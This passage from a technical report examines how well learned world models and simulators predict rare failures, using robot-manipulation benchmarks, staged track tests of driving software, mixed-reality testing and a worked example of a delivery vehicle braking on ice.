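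*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) adjusts each model's forecasts for such systematic tendencies before comparing them, and finds that AI models are then the most informative in most settings, including at record-breaking levels. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, find that probabilistic AI models beat ECMWF's ensemble on record-breaking heat in every region examined. *Beyond the record* (2026) reports an advantage on most variables even beyond local records. But a local record can still resemble events elsewhere in the training data, so these tests are probably easier than ones that remove all strong storms worldwide from training.

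The dispute over scoring also applies to the delivery vehicle. In a test containing only collisions, a world model that predicted a collision on every street would show zero optimism, but a planner using it would never send the vehicle out. An evaluator therefore also needs cases in which the vehicle stopped in time.

### Adding bad driving from a simulator

Developers can fill gaps in real data with simulated data rather than rely on a model to extrapolate. *ReSim* (Yang, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) did this for a world model that generates driving video. It combined about 4 million clips of real driving from the web, 85,000 real clips with recorded actions, and 88,000 clips from the driving simulator CARLA. Some CARLA clips show a competent driving program, and others show a car with randomly chosen steering and speed, which can crash or leave the road without hurting anyone.

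The simulator data improved predictions even for ordinary driving. Yang and colleagues compared the path in the generated video with the path they had asked for, using 540 clips from a real dataset that the model hadn't trained on. The error was 1.18 without the simulator data and 0.86 with it. The real videos had an error of 0.58, because estimating a path from video introduces some error.

For hazardous actions, people watched videos from different models and judged which looked more realistic and which better followed the requested path. ReSim received the most votes on both questions. In the paper's examples, an earlier model ignored a command to steer off the road, and ReSim without the simulator data could lose the structure of the scene. With the simulator data, ReSim showed the car leaving the road.

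This is good evidence that the added data made the model follow dangerous commands better. It is weaker evidence that the predicted consequences are right, because people can't tell from a video whether a real car would have stopped or skidded. An evaluator could run a stricter test by withholding some of CARLA's crashes and comparing the model's predictions with them. That test would still rely on CARLA's physics, so if CARLA's tyres gripped ice too well, the model could learn the same mistake and pass.

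Yang and colleagues also tested whether ReSim helps choose between actions. They took 300 difficult scenes in which one of two driving policies failed and the other succeeded. A second network, trained on CARLA's penalties for collisions and other faults, scored the video that ReSim generated for each policy's planned path. Choosing the higher-scoring path earned 74.1 points on the benchmark, compared with 69.7 without the simulator data and 66.8 for averaging the two paths. A perfect choice in every scene would have earned 94.2.

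### Testing a developer's training recipe

An outside evaluator could ask a developer to repeat the cyclone experiment using the same network design, data processing and training settings as its own model. The developer would remove a class of failures from the data, train a new model and run it on the removed cases. The evaluator would need the predictions and the withheld recordings, but not the full dataset or the model's weights.

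The developer needs real records of the withheld class. Suppose the delivery company has 400 recorded skids on wet leaves, all harmless. The evaluator could define a skid by a measurement, such as the difference between wheel speed and vehicle speed, because a search for the label "skid" might miss some. The developer would then remove the skids and the seconds on either side from the training data. Following Sun and colleagues, it would also train control models with the same amount of other data removed, and repeat each training run from several random starting points.

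The evaluator would then test the models on the withheld skids and on successful stops on leaves, to measure how often each model predicts a safe stop where the vehicle skidded and whether its uncertainty estimates rise in those cases. The recordings allow only action replay, because nobody knows what would have happened if the driver had steered instead of braking. The evaluator would need a simulator to test the planner as well, and could then execute plans after searches of different lengths, as Tian and colleagues did.

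Testing several degrees of severity also helps, because a model can be right at one of them by chance. In the heat-wave experiment described earlier, Lancelin and colleagues found that their emulator gave the right frequency for French heat waves that occur about once in 2,000 years, but only because the curve of its predictions happened to cross the true curve at that point.

Removing the data completely may be difficult. Yang and colleagues built ReSim on a pretrained video generator, and many developers start the same way. The generator's original training videos might include cars skidding on leaves, and deleting the company's own 400 skids would not remove those. Training from scratch would solve this but could be very expensive, and a smaller, cheaper model might not extrapolate the way the larger one does.

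A model that passes this test may still be inaccurate in the real failure states, because the result depends on what is left in the data. If Sun and colleagues had removed strong storms only from the North Atlantic, FourCastNet would have seemed fairly good at forecasting storms unlike any it had trained on. When they removed strong storms worldwide, they found that it had relied on those in other basins. Similarly, the delivery company's model might pass the test on leaves because the log still contains skids on loose gravel, but the log may contain nothing similar to ice. Leaves are also easier for a camera to see than a thin film of ice.

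The evaluator learns more from a failed test. If the retrained model confidently predicts safe stops on wet leaves, the training recipe can produce a model that misses a danger absent from its data and gives no warning. The company would then need other evidence before claiming that its model's predictions are valid on ice.

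## Comparing predicted and executed failures in robot manipulation

Recordings of skidding vehicles are scarce, but a robot arm can safely drop a cup hundreds of times. Researchers can therefore run the same task in a world model and on a robot, then compare the failures. These experiments give fairly direct evidence of how well world models predict failure, although they cover ordinary failures rather than rare ones.

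### How the pairs work

Each pair consists of a run in the world model and a reference execution from the same starting scene, either on a real robot or in a conventional simulator with hand-coded physics. An evaluator can use such pairs to correct a simulated failure rate, as described earlier, and to identify the kinds of mistakes a model makes.

In a closed-loop test, the same policy controls both runs but may choose different actions because it sees different images. Action replay uses the same actions in both runs.

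Tests on a real robot show what actually happens, but each run takes up hardware and requires someone to reset the scene, which is never exactly the same twice. A conventional simulator can restart from an identical state any number of times and check automatically whether the task succeeded. However, as with CARLA, a world model can match the simulator and still be wrong about the real world.

### Agreement on success rates

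The simplest comparison is between predicted and real success rates. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, using real robots and closed-loop tests. They trained Veo 2, Google DeepMind's video generator, further on robot data to predict four camera views from a starting image and a sequence of robot poses. They then tested eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot on five tasks, such as putting a bar into the pocket of a lunch bag, across 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Each rollout lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether it showed success.

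The model ranked the eight policies accurately, and its predicted success rates had a strong linear correlation with the real rates but were lower. A developer could use this model to choose between policies, but not to estimate how often a policy fails.

Choromanski and colleagues also edited the starting images to add a coloured cloth, a soft toy or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle, then built the same scenes in the laboratory. For the best policy, the model predicted that toys would reduce success least, the cloth more and the unfamiliar object most. The real runs broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.86. The model was less useful for comparing policies on unfamiliar objects, because all of them had low success rates there. (The team also used the model to look for unsafe behaviour, which it then re-enacted with props.)

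*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports even closer agreement for its model, HF-WM. The study used six policies from RoboArena, a public ranking of robot policies based on real runs, with 90 matched sessions for each. HF-WM received the first image and the recorded actions from each session and predicted the rest of the video. GPT-5 judged the 540 predicted videos. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.983, and the average difference was 2.41 percentage points. The only ranking error that counted was a predicted tie between two policies whose real results differed by one session.

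HF-WM's test used action replay, which is easier than a closed loop because recorded actions contain clues about the outcome. Suppose the gripper closes beside a cup instead of around it. The policy observes the cup still on the table and reaches for it again. In action replay, the model receives that second reach as input, which suggests that the first one failed. In a closed loop, the model has to predict the miss without this clue. If it wrongly shows the cup in the gripper, the policy moves to the shelf, and all its later actions differ from the real ones.

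Replay is harder in one respect, because recorded actions can't adjust to the model's errors, whereas a policy that sees the predicted image can correct its reach if the model places the cup a centimetre too far left. Even so, replay is weaker evidence of whether a model can replace real testing, because someone has to run the robot to record the actions, and by then the outcome is already known.

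Planning also requires predictions for actions that nobody has recorded. Tu and colleagues tested this on a small scale in a conventional simulator. At each decision, a policy proposed four short action sequences, HF-WM predicted the result of each, and a separate scoring model picked the best. The success rate over 90 tasks rose only from 27.8 to 30.0 per cent. Mistakes by the scoring model or a lack of good proposals could also explain the small gain.

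Success rates also can't show whether a model predicts failure in the right sessions, just as a model can predict the correct collision rate even if every collision it predicts is false.

### Predicting success for actions that should fail

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, tested whether models predict failure when given actions that should fail. They altered action sequences that had succeeded, but kept the starting scene the same. In the altered sequences, the robot grips too weakly, lets go too early, lets the object slip while carrying it, shakes during contact, tilts its wrist or overshoots the object. For models that take written instructions instead of motor commands, the researchers described the same mistakes in words. Automated judges then decided whether each predicted video still showed success.

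The study covered twelve model configurations. The six that take motor commands predicted success for 51 to 87 per cent of the altered actions, and the six that take written instructions did so for 13 to 69 per cent. Kling 3.0 Omni, a commercial video generator, completed every ordinary task but also predicted success for 64 per cent of the altered actions.

Further training on recordings of successful demonstrations by a humanoid robot made the smaller version of DreamDojo, a robot world model, much better at ordinary tasks but worse at predicting failure. The share of ordinary tasks it completed rose from 14 to 92 per cent, while its optimism rose from 51 to 77 per cent. A likely reason is survivorship bias, since successful demonstrations rarely show failed attempts. Making the model larger didn't help. The version with seven times as many parameters had an optimism of 87 per cent both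 before and after this training.

Wan 2.1, an openly available video generator, had the lowest optimism at 13 per cent, but it completed only 58 per cent of ordinary tasks. In a pilot study, people judged 7 per cent of its videos of altered actions to be physically plausible. A model that seldom produces a recognisable success will have low optimism whatever action it receives.

MiraBench's main weakness is that Yang and colleagues assume the altered actions fail and don't execute them to check. A weak grip, for example, can still hold a light object. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, executed similarly altered actions in a conventional simulator. In their largest test set, 1,196 of the 1,680 altered sequences still succeeded. Some of their alterations were mild, so the share of altered actions that would succeed in MiraBench may be much lower. But whenever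 an altered action would have worked, MiraBench counts a correct prediction of success as optimism.

### Types, stages and boundaries of failure

A world model may correctly predict that a policy fails but be wrong about how. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined this with closed-loop tests of seven world models. Their reference executions include some on a real humanoid robot, but the main results come from RoboTwin, a conventional simulator of a two-armed robot. They ran each of five policies 50 times on each of 20 tasks in RoboTwin, for 5,000 reference executions, and repeated the runs in each world model from corresponding starting scenes.

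One test concerns the reason for failure. A planning failure means that the robot goes for the wrong object or does things in the wrong order. An execution failure means that it attempts the right step but does it badly, for example by dropping the cup. For each policy and task, the type frequency error is

½ ( |*f*(planning) − *f̂*(planning)| + |*f*(execution) − *f̂*(execution)| ),

where *f* is the share of all runs that end in that type of failure in the reference, and *f̂* is the same share in the world model.

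Suppose a policy has 10 planning failures and 15 execution failures in 50 reference runs, which gives shares of 0.2 and 0.3. In 50 runs in the world model, it has 20 planning failures and 5 execution failures, which gives shares of 0.4 and 0.1. Each share is off by 20 percentage points, so the type frequency error is 0.2. Comparing success rates would show no error, because the rate is 50 per cent in both cases. A developer relying on the world model would try to improve the policy's choice of objects when its main problem was its grip.

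The average error across tasks and policies ranged from 15.9 percentage points for the best model to 33.5 for the worst. Some error would arise by chance even with a perfect model, because the same policy doesn't always behave the same way. To measure this, Zhang and colleagues ran the simulator a second time and compared the two runs. The error between them was 6.1 points, so chance explains only part of the models' errors.

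Another test divides each task into stages, such as reaching, grasping, moving and placing, and records the earliest stage at which the run decisively fails. When the task was to arrange blocks by size, one policy failed in the simulator while grasping the small block in 66 per cent of runs and while placing it in 16 per cent. In DreamDojo, the same policy failed while grasping the block in 6 per cent of runs and while placing it in 46 per cent.

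The models were also poor at predicting which policies fail at which stage. DW05 had the best correlation on success rates, at 0.597, but its correlation on the frequency of failure at each stage was only 0.052. No model scored above 0.095 on this second measure. Two runs of the simulator correlated at 0.942 on success rates and 0.903 on stage frequencies, so stage frequencies are nearly as repeatable as success rates, and a good model should be able to predict them.

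The third test covers failure boundaries, where a small change in the scene turns success into failure. It is the closest of the three to the icy street, where a slight drop in temperature can have the same effect. Zhang and colleagues changed the position, orientation or size of an object in small steps and ran the policy ten times in the simulator at each step. They selected 60 pairs of neighbouring conditions whose success rates differed by at least 30 percentage points. They then remeasured the success rates in the simulator with new random seeds, so that lucky or unlucky runs during selection would not exaggerate the differences.

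Each of the seven models predicted the change in success for all 60 pairs, and 95.2 per cent of the 420 predictions understated the change. In one case, turning a bottle by a further 20 degrees reduced a policy's success rate from 100 per cent to zero. Four models predicted an increase, one predicted no change, and the other two predicted a fall of only 20 percentage points.

The choice of pairs explains part of the 95.2 per cent. Every pair has a large change in the simulator, and no model can overstate a fall from 100 per cent to zero. Testing whether the models also predict boundaries that don't exist would require pairs with no real change. But the understatement was large, with an average error in the size of the change of between 46 and 72 percentage points, depending on the model and the kind of change, compared with 2 or less when the simulator ran again.

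The models also often failed to predict the direction of the change. The best model for each kind of change predicted the correct direction in 69 per cent of pairs for position, 59 per cent for orientation and 76 per cent for size. A predicted tie counts as wrong, and ties are fairly likely with ten runs per condition, so a score below 50 per cent isn't necessarily worse than guessing.

### Altered actions with known outcomes

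Xu and colleagues use altered actions to repair models as well as test them. Their method, CureWM, takes a successful demonstration and changes its actions from a chosen moment onwards, at several levels of severity. A simulator or a real robot then executes each altered sequence, and the researchers record whether it succeeds. They train an existing world model further on the failures and the altered sequences that still worked.

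Because the altered and original sequences begin identically, the model can learn which later actions determine success or failure. It seems to learn this less well from failures in a policy's own runs. Xu and colleagues compared training on 140 such failures with training on 140 altered demonstrations, using the same successful runs and the same amount of training. The model scored successful actions higher than failing ones by an average of 0.014 after training on the policy's failures and 0.124 after training on the altered demonstrations. The two sets also differed in the type and timing of failures, so the shared beginnings may not be the only cause of the larger gap.

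The main tests used LIBERO, a conventional simulator with several groups of tasks. The model gives each action sequence a value, and the researchers counted any value above 0.5 as a prediction of success. The false-alarm rate is the share of successful sequences for which the model predicts failure. The researchers also report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher value than a randomly chosen failure. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

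The table compares CureWM with the same model after an equal number of training steps on the official data alone. CureWM used altered actions only from the LIBERO-Goal group.

| Task group | Optimism, official data → CureWM | False alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | 79.55% → 30.17% | 31.0% → 38.0% | 0.495 → 0.743 |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 64.03% → 47.68% | 36.3% → 35.0% | 0.522 → 0.629 |
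| LIBERO-Object | 53.85% → 37.41% | 57.4% → 59.4% | 0.466 → 0.587 |
| LIBERO-10 | 2.51% → 2.51% | 99.1% → 99.4% | 0.483 → 0.493 |

On LIBERO-Goal, missed failures fell from 385 to 146 out of 484, while false alarms rose from about 371 to 454 out of 1,196. This is an improvement if a missed failure is worse than a false alarm. However, the 146 missed failures (an optimism of 30.17 per cent) came from the best of four separately trained CureWM models. The worst had an optimism of 43.0 per cent, and the average was 37.9 per cent.

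The LIBERO-10 results show why an evaluator needs to measure discrimination as well as optimism. The model predicted failure for 350 of 359 failing sequences, an optimism of 2.51 per cent, but it also predicted failure for 329 of 331 successful ones. It gave nearly every sequence a low value, and its AUROC of 0.493 means that these values separated successes from failures no better than chance. Someone who saw only the optimism figures would wrongly conclude that the model worked best on these tasks.

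Training can produce the same effect. In another experiment, Xu and colleagues labelled all the altered sequences as failures, including 580 that had succeeded. The average value for successful actions was then 0.147, compared with 0.582 for CureWM, and the gap between successes and failures shrank from 0.282 to 0.103. The model gave lower values to both successes and failures, which is a reason to execute altered actions to check whether they really fail.

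The AUROC in the table compares sequences from different starting scenes, so a model could raise it by learning which scenes are difficult. The gap in values is more relevant to planning because it compares a failing sequence with a successful one from the same start. This gap rose from 0.003 to 0.282 on LIBERO-Goal, so the improvement didn't come only from recognising hard scenes.

Xu and colleagues also tested a different model on a real arm that picks up a cup and puts it down. The model predicted success for 27 of 30 failing sequences after a further round of training on successful demonstrations, and for 10 of 30 with CureWM. They classified the predictions automatically by whether each predicted final image was closer to a recorded success or a recorded failure, so the measure works only if someone has already executed both sequences.

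These repairs have several limits, most of which Xu and colleagues point out. Only 53 of the 484 failures on LIBERO-Goal came from demonstrations absent from the official training data. Results were uneven when training and testing used different types of altered actions. The hardware tests involved one robot and two objects, and repairing the model's predictions for a cup did not clearly improve them for a cube.

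Better predictions didn't reliably lead to better control. The LIBERO model also serves as a policy, and on a separate set of simulated kitchen tasks, training on altered grasps reduced its success at opening a drawer from 28 to 17 out of 30 attempts. Using the repaired model to choose among several candidate actions had no statistically clear benefit.

### Repair without execution

Executing every altered action takes time and may not be possible if the action is dangerous. In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repaired a world model without executing such actions. They altered recorded movements, had the model predict videos of the results, and trained it to avoid visible defects, such as an object that rises with the gripper after a missed grasp. A second network, trained on human annotations of thousands of videos, detected these defects.

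Three annotators judged videos of 160 altered movements, and the share with a defect in how the robot and object interact fell from 48.12 to 6.25 per cent. The videos became much more plausible, but the annotators had no reference execution to compare them with. If the gripper closes on the very edge of a cup, the grip may hold or the cup may slip. Videos of either outcome can look plausible, so the annotators couldn't tell which one was right.

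GE-Sim 2.0's results are consistent with the idea that plausible videos often show the wrong failure. Its interaction defect rate was only 7.50 per cent in the same comparison, but in WorldFailBench its type frequency error was 18.4 percentage points and its stage correlation was about zero. The two studies used different robots and tasks, so these results aren't directly comparable.

HF-WM's training also includes altered actions with unknown outcomes, but Tu and colleagues tested the model against 100 recorded failures of a real robot. They inferred the robot's movements from each predicted video and compared them with the actual commands. Training on the altered actions reduced the average error on failed runs from 0.374 to 0.336 and left the error on successful runs unchanged at 0.328. This is evidence that the predicted arm moves correctly during a failure, but not that the predicted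 cup lands where the real one did.

### Errors in judging the videos

A person or an automated judge has to decide whether a video shows success or failure. Yang and colleagues report that MiraBench's automated judges agreed with human experts in more than 85 per cent of cases. That is probably good enough to find large differences between models, but it can distort the figures. If a judge is wrong 15 per cent of the time in both directions, a true optimism of 10 per cent will appear as 22 per cent, and a true optimism of 90 per cent will appear as 78 per cent.

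Zhang and colleagues used two commercial AI models as judges, which agreed on 90.1 per cent of videos, and a human expert settled the rest. Because both judges can make the same mistake, the researchers also compared a sample of the agreed judgements with a person's, and 97 per cent matched. For reference runs, the simulator's own check determined whether the task had succeeded. A misjudged world-model video therefore counts as an error by the world model, while the comparison of the simulator with itself doesn't include this source of error.

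Automatic measures can also be wrong mainly in one direction. In the first of the tests with the real arm and cup, the automatic measure classed 13 of 15 predicted videos of failing actions as successes before the repair and 6 of 15 after it. Three people who did not know which model had made each video classed 8 as successes before the repair and none after it. The model improved by both assessments, but the automatic measure considerably overstated how often it wrongly predicted success.

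For HF-WM, GPT-5 judged the predicted videos and people judged the real runs. The success rates were close, but Tu and colleagues don't report how often the two verdicts agreed for the same session. If the model showed too many successes and GPT-5 judged too strictly, the two errors could cancel out and produce an accurate rate.

These errors matter much more when failures are rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 predicted videos show a failure and that the judge is right 97 per cent of the time. It will find 97 of the failures, but it will report failure in 297 of the 9,900 videos that show success. About three-quarters of the reported failures will be false, and the estimated failure rate will be about four times too high. For a failure that occurs once in a million runs, false reports would outnumber real ones by about 30,000 to one.

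### Why the studies disagree

It may seem odd that HF-WM reached a correlation of 0.983 on success rates when the best of seven models in WorldFailBench reached 0.597. One possible reason is the choice of policies. If a model's errors are unrelated to how good each policy is, the correlation is roughly

*r* = S / √(S² + E²),

where S is the standard deviation of the real success rates and E is that of the model's errors. With E at 5 percentage points, policies whose success rates have a standard deviation of 25 points give a correlation of 0.98. If the policies are more alike, with a standard deviation of 5 points, the same model gets only 0.71. A developer can therefore improve the correlation by including a few very bad policies in the test.

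Similarity between the policies in WorldFailBench can't alone explain the low figures. Three of the five are the same policy trained on different amounts of data, so they may well be similar. But the simulator's correlation with itself was 0.942, so the policies differed enough for an accurate model to score well.

How the studies combined their results probably matters too. Tu and colleagues calculated one success rate per policy over all 90 sessions, so overestimates on some tasks could cancel underestimates on others. Zhang and colleagues calculated a correlation within each task and then averaged the correlations, which prevents this.

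The difference between action replay and closed-loop testing is another likely cause, for the reasons given above. The Veo test was closed-loop and still found a strong correlation, so this difference isn't decisive. However, Veo's rollouts lasted only eight seconds and showed tasks similar to those in its training data, while some WorldFailBench tasks have eight stages. In longer tasks, errors have more time to build up and change what the policy does next.

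In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, Scardecchia and Yang (2026) changed how a world model compresses images while keeping its training budget the same. This change alone raised the correlation between predicted and real policy results by up to 0.45, with an AI model judging the videos.

The studies also seem to disagree about the direction of the errors. The Veo-based model predicted too few successes, while most of the models in MiraBench predicted too many. The same model could do both, because the policies in the Veo test mostly chose sensible actions and MiraBench supplied bad ones. Choromanski and colleagues mention objects that appear from nowhere during contact, which could easily make a model predict failure for a run that would have succeeded. A model might wrongly predict failure in 20 of 80 real successes this way, and success in 10 of 20 real failures. Its predicted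 success rate would then be 70 per cent instead of 80, which looks cautious, but its optimism would be 50 per cent.

### Ordinary failures and dangerous ones

Dropped cups are common and easy to record, so if a model underestimates how often a robot drops them, there is little reason to trust its predictions about collisions that are missing from its training data. A model that predicts dropped cups accurately deserves more trust, but it is hard to say how much more, because ordinary failures differ from rare, dangerous ones in several ways.

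Failures in robot manipulation are much more frequent than the rare failures this report covers. In the block-sorting task, the policy failed in 88 per cent of its reference runs, so 50 runs were enough to show where it went wrong. A failure that happens once in a million trips would probably not occur in any of the 5,000 reference runs.

The manipulation failures also have more familiar causes. An altered grasp happens in a known scene, with the same gripper and friction as in the training data. On the icy street, the action is unfamiliar and the friction is different too, which the camera may not detect. The failure boundaries in WorldFailBench are closer to the icy street case, but they involve visible changes such as a turned bottle, and the models did poorly even on those.

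Altered demonstrations also differ from the actions a planner would choose. The researchers picked the alterations without using the world model, whereas a planner's search favours actions that the model overrates. A model may therefore overrate a planner's actions by more than the amount measured on altered demonstrations.

The most reliable of these methods also requires executing the failing action. A robot can release a cup too early a hundred times to produce a hundred correctly labelled failures, but the delivery company can't collect data by braking late in front of pedestrians. It could brake hard on an empty icy road and add the results to the training data, but the improvement might not carry over to other streets. CureWM's repairs carried over only partly from one group of simulated tasks to others, and on LIBERO-10 they made almost no difference.

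## Staging dangerous situations with tracks, dummies and props

The delivery company can stage late braking with a padded dummy in place of a pedestrian. Staging a dangerous situation means replacing whatever could get hurt with something that can't, while keeping the rest as real as possible.

The world model first generates many cases, for example by varying when the pedestrian steps out, and predicts whether the vehicle will stop in time in each. The evaluator then stages some of the predicted collisions and some of the predicted safe stops on a closed track. The safe stops are included because a danger the model missed can turn up only among them. The predicted collisions that do happen on the track reveal faults that someone can fix.

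### The GoMentum study

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues staged tests with a full-size car at GoMentum Station, a test site in California. The car, running Baidu's open-source driving software Apollo, turned right at a junction while a motor pulled a dummy across the road on a low platform. The dummy paused partway and then continued.

The researchers first drove the same software through a digital copy of the site 1,294 times, varying when the pedestrian set off, how far it walked before hesitating, and how long it hesitated. A run counted as unsafe if the car's centre came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian's centre, which happened in 2 per cent of the simulated runs. For the track, they chose two unsafe cases, two comfortably safe ones, and three that were safe in simulation but close to unsafe cases, and ran each two to five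 times.

| Prediction | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Safe | 1 | 14 | 15 |

The predictions were correct for 62.5 per cent of the runs predicted to be unsafe, including one in which the car hit the dummy, and for 93.3 per cent of the runs predicted to be safe. The 95 per cent intervals are wide, at 24 to 91 per cent for the first figure and 68 to 99.8 per cent for the second, and are probably still too narrow because they treat 23 runs of only seven cases as independent. Counted by case, both predicted-unsafe cases produced at least one unsafe run (95 per cent interval 16 to 100 per cent), and four of the five predicted-safe cases produced none (28 to 99 per cent).

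The one missed danger was a marginal case. The car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, where the simulator had predicted 5.85.

The simulator predicted safety for one of the six unsafe runs in the table, but that fraction can't be used as its optimism across all the simulated cases. The researchers chose how many cases of each kind to stage, and unsafe cases were far more common on the track than in the simulation. If the rates in the table held for all the simulated cases, 1.25 per cent of cases would be correctly predicted dangers (5/8 of the 2 per cent predicted to be dangerous) and 6.5 per cent would be missed dangers (1/15 of the 98 per cent predicted to be safe). The optimism would then be 84 per cent.

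That figure is probably much too high, because ten of the 15 predicted-safe runs came from the marginal cases. All five runs of comfortably safe cases were safe, but that result is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 45 per cent. The study therefore shows almost nothing about how optimistic the simulator is.

Some of the disagreement also came from the staging. The dummy's platform couldn't start automatically at the right moment, so someone started it by hand when a countdown ended. In five runs of one marginal case, the smallest distance between car and dummy ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres. To separate the two sources of error, Fremont and colleagues simulated four of the track runs again, five times each, using the actual timings from the track. They measured the difference between two of the car's paths as the largest gap in position or timing. This difference averaged 5 to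 11 metres or seconds between track and simulation, compared with 1 to 4 between repeated simulations. They concluded that the simulator was good at finding useful track tests but not accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

The simulator was also a conventional one. It combined streets built from laser scans and photographs with hand-coded models of how vehicles move. The study is a good example of the method, but it gives no evidence about learned world models.

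### Hazards predicted by a learned model

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* reports part of this test on a learned video model. For the safety experiment, the researchers generated pictures of hazards in a robot's workspace and paired each picture with an instruction. A language model kept only scenes in which the danger depended on both the picture and the instruction, and in which the instruction was ambiguous enough to allow a harmful choice. The video model then predicted what the robot would do.

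When told to grab a red block quickly, the predicted robot touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it did so without first moving a pair of scissors out of the way. The researchers rebuilt these scenes with props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe ways.

The paper illustrates these two cases and refers to more examples online. It doesn't report how many scenes were tried, how many were predicted to be unsafe or how many were staged, and it doesn't report staging any scene that the model predicted to be safe. Its results therefore fill only the cell of the two-by-two table for correctly predicted dangers. They show that the model can find real hazards, which is useful to a developer, but a model that missed fifty other hazards could have produced the same results.

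### Mixed reality and later paired tests

Virtual obstacles are a newer alternative to dummies. In mixed-reality testing, a real vehicle drives on a real surface while a computer inserts simulated objects into its camera images and laser scans. *Sim-on-Wheels* (2023) did this with a car and virtual jaywalkers.

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compared mixed reality with pure simulation and with real obstacles, using a small model car on indoor tracks. It tested two driving programs: a neural network that steers from camera images and a conventional program that detects obstacles by laser. A run failed if the car left the track or hit an obstacle.

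| Program and track | Real failures | Simulated failures | Mixed-reality failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, obstacles at a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Laser, obstacles at a bend | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| All other combinations | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |

The simulator reproduced none of the real car's seven failures, although its overall failure rate was similar, at 5 in 29 compared with 7 in 29. All five simulated failures occurred in combinations where the real car never failed. Mixed reality produced the same number of failures as the real car in every combination.

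The simulator's main weakness was its simulated sensor data. When the researchers gave the laser-based program the true positions of the obstacles, it completed all eight runs at the bend both in simulation and in reality.

With mixed reality, the delivery vehicle could brake hard on real ice in front of a virtual pedestrian. The test would then use the tyres' real grip, which the world model may predict wrongly. However, a simulator would still generate the pedestrian's appearance, so the test could miss a failure to detect a real person. Fremont and colleagues attribute their one collision to a detection failure in which Apollo did not detect the dummy for at least a second.

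The model-car experiment also used a conventional simulator, built with a game engine. Studies of learned simulators have mostly made other comparisons. *NeuroNCAP* (2024) builds its simulator from recorded drives and tests driving software in collision scenes inspired by Europe's car safety ratings, but the collisions happen only in simulation. *A Vehicle-in-the-Loop Simulator with AI-Powered Digital Twins for Testing Automated Driving Controllers* (2025) found that, in ordinary driving, a learned model matched the path of a real scaled-down car better than a hand-written one did.

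*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real driving. Of these, 132 compared simulation with reality directly, but only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions. Only six used neural rendering, which reconstructs scenes from recordings with a learned model, and 14 used diffusion models, the type of video generator that includes Veo. No one seems to have published a two-by-two table from staged tests of a learned driving simulator yet.

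### Waabi's realism score

Waabi, a company that develops self-driving trucks, has published the best-known figure for a learned driving simulator. In *Simulator realism*, its founder, Urtasun (2025), reports a score of 99.7 per cent for the company's simulator, Waabi World. This is a developer's claim, and Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) notes that Waabi used its own testing method.

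The method itself is sensible. Waabi recreates a real drive in the simulator, lets the same version of its driving software drive through it in a closed loop, and compares the two paths. The score is

(1 − average relative distance) × 100.

Urtasun argues that pairing is better than comparing overall statistics, because a simulated truck could brake hard as often as a real one but for different reasons. The model-car results support her argument.

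The score is an average, though, so it can stay high even if the simulator does badly in a few scenarios. If a simulator scored 99.9 per cent in 990 ordinary scenarios and 80 per cent in ten where the real truck braked hard and the simulated one drove on, its average would still be 99.7 per cent. Waabi's announcement doesn't state how many scenarios the score covers, how much the results vary between them or whether any involved a near miss. The five examples it gives, which score between 99.0 and 99.8 per cent, are all routine lane changes and merges.

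It also doesn't explain what the distance is relative to. If that is the distance travelled, a score of 99.7 per cent over 600 metres allows an average gap of 1.8 metres, about half the width of a lane. A gap of that size hardly matters on an empty motorway, but it could determine whether a truck hits a stopped car.

Waabi also uses its simulator for mixed-reality tests with a real truck on a track. Urtasun (2025), in *The ultimate driving test for AI*, describes virtual pedestrians, animals and drunk drivers but does not compare them with physical obstacles. If Waabi staged some of the same scenes with dummies and published every outcome, its claim would be much easier to assess.

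### Dividing 40 staged tests

Suppose the town can afford 40 staged tests of the delivery vehicle on ice. The world model has generated 10,000 icy encounters and predicts a collision in 200 of them. The evaluator has to decide how many tests to use for predicted collisions and how many for predicted safe stops.

The table assumes that 80 per cent of the predicted collisions happen when staged, and that each test uses a different case drawn at random from its group. The third column uses the exact form of the rule of three. The last column assumes that 1 in 20 of the predicted safe stops would end in a collision.

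| Predicted collisions / safe stops staged | 95% interval for the share of predicted collisions that are real | 95% upper limit on missed dangers among safe stops, if none appears | Chance of finding at least one missed danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 / 0 | 64–91% | No limit | 0% |
| 30 / 10 | 61–92% | 26% | 40% |
| 20 / 20 | 56–94% | 14% | 64% |
| 10 / 30 | 44–97% | 10% | 79% |
| 0 / 40 | No information | 7% | 87% |

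A developer looking for faults to fix might choose 30 tests where the model predicts a collision and 10 where it predicts none. The town should prefer something like 10 and 30, because a false alarm delays a parcel, while a missed danger could injure someone. Ten tests are still enough to notice if most of the predicted collisions are false.

However, even 30 safe stops in a row would be weak evidence. They would be compatible with collisions in up to 9.5 per cent of the 9,800 predicted safe stops. That would mean about 930 missed dangers, compared with about 160 correctly predicted collisions, so the model's optimism could be as high as 85 per cent.

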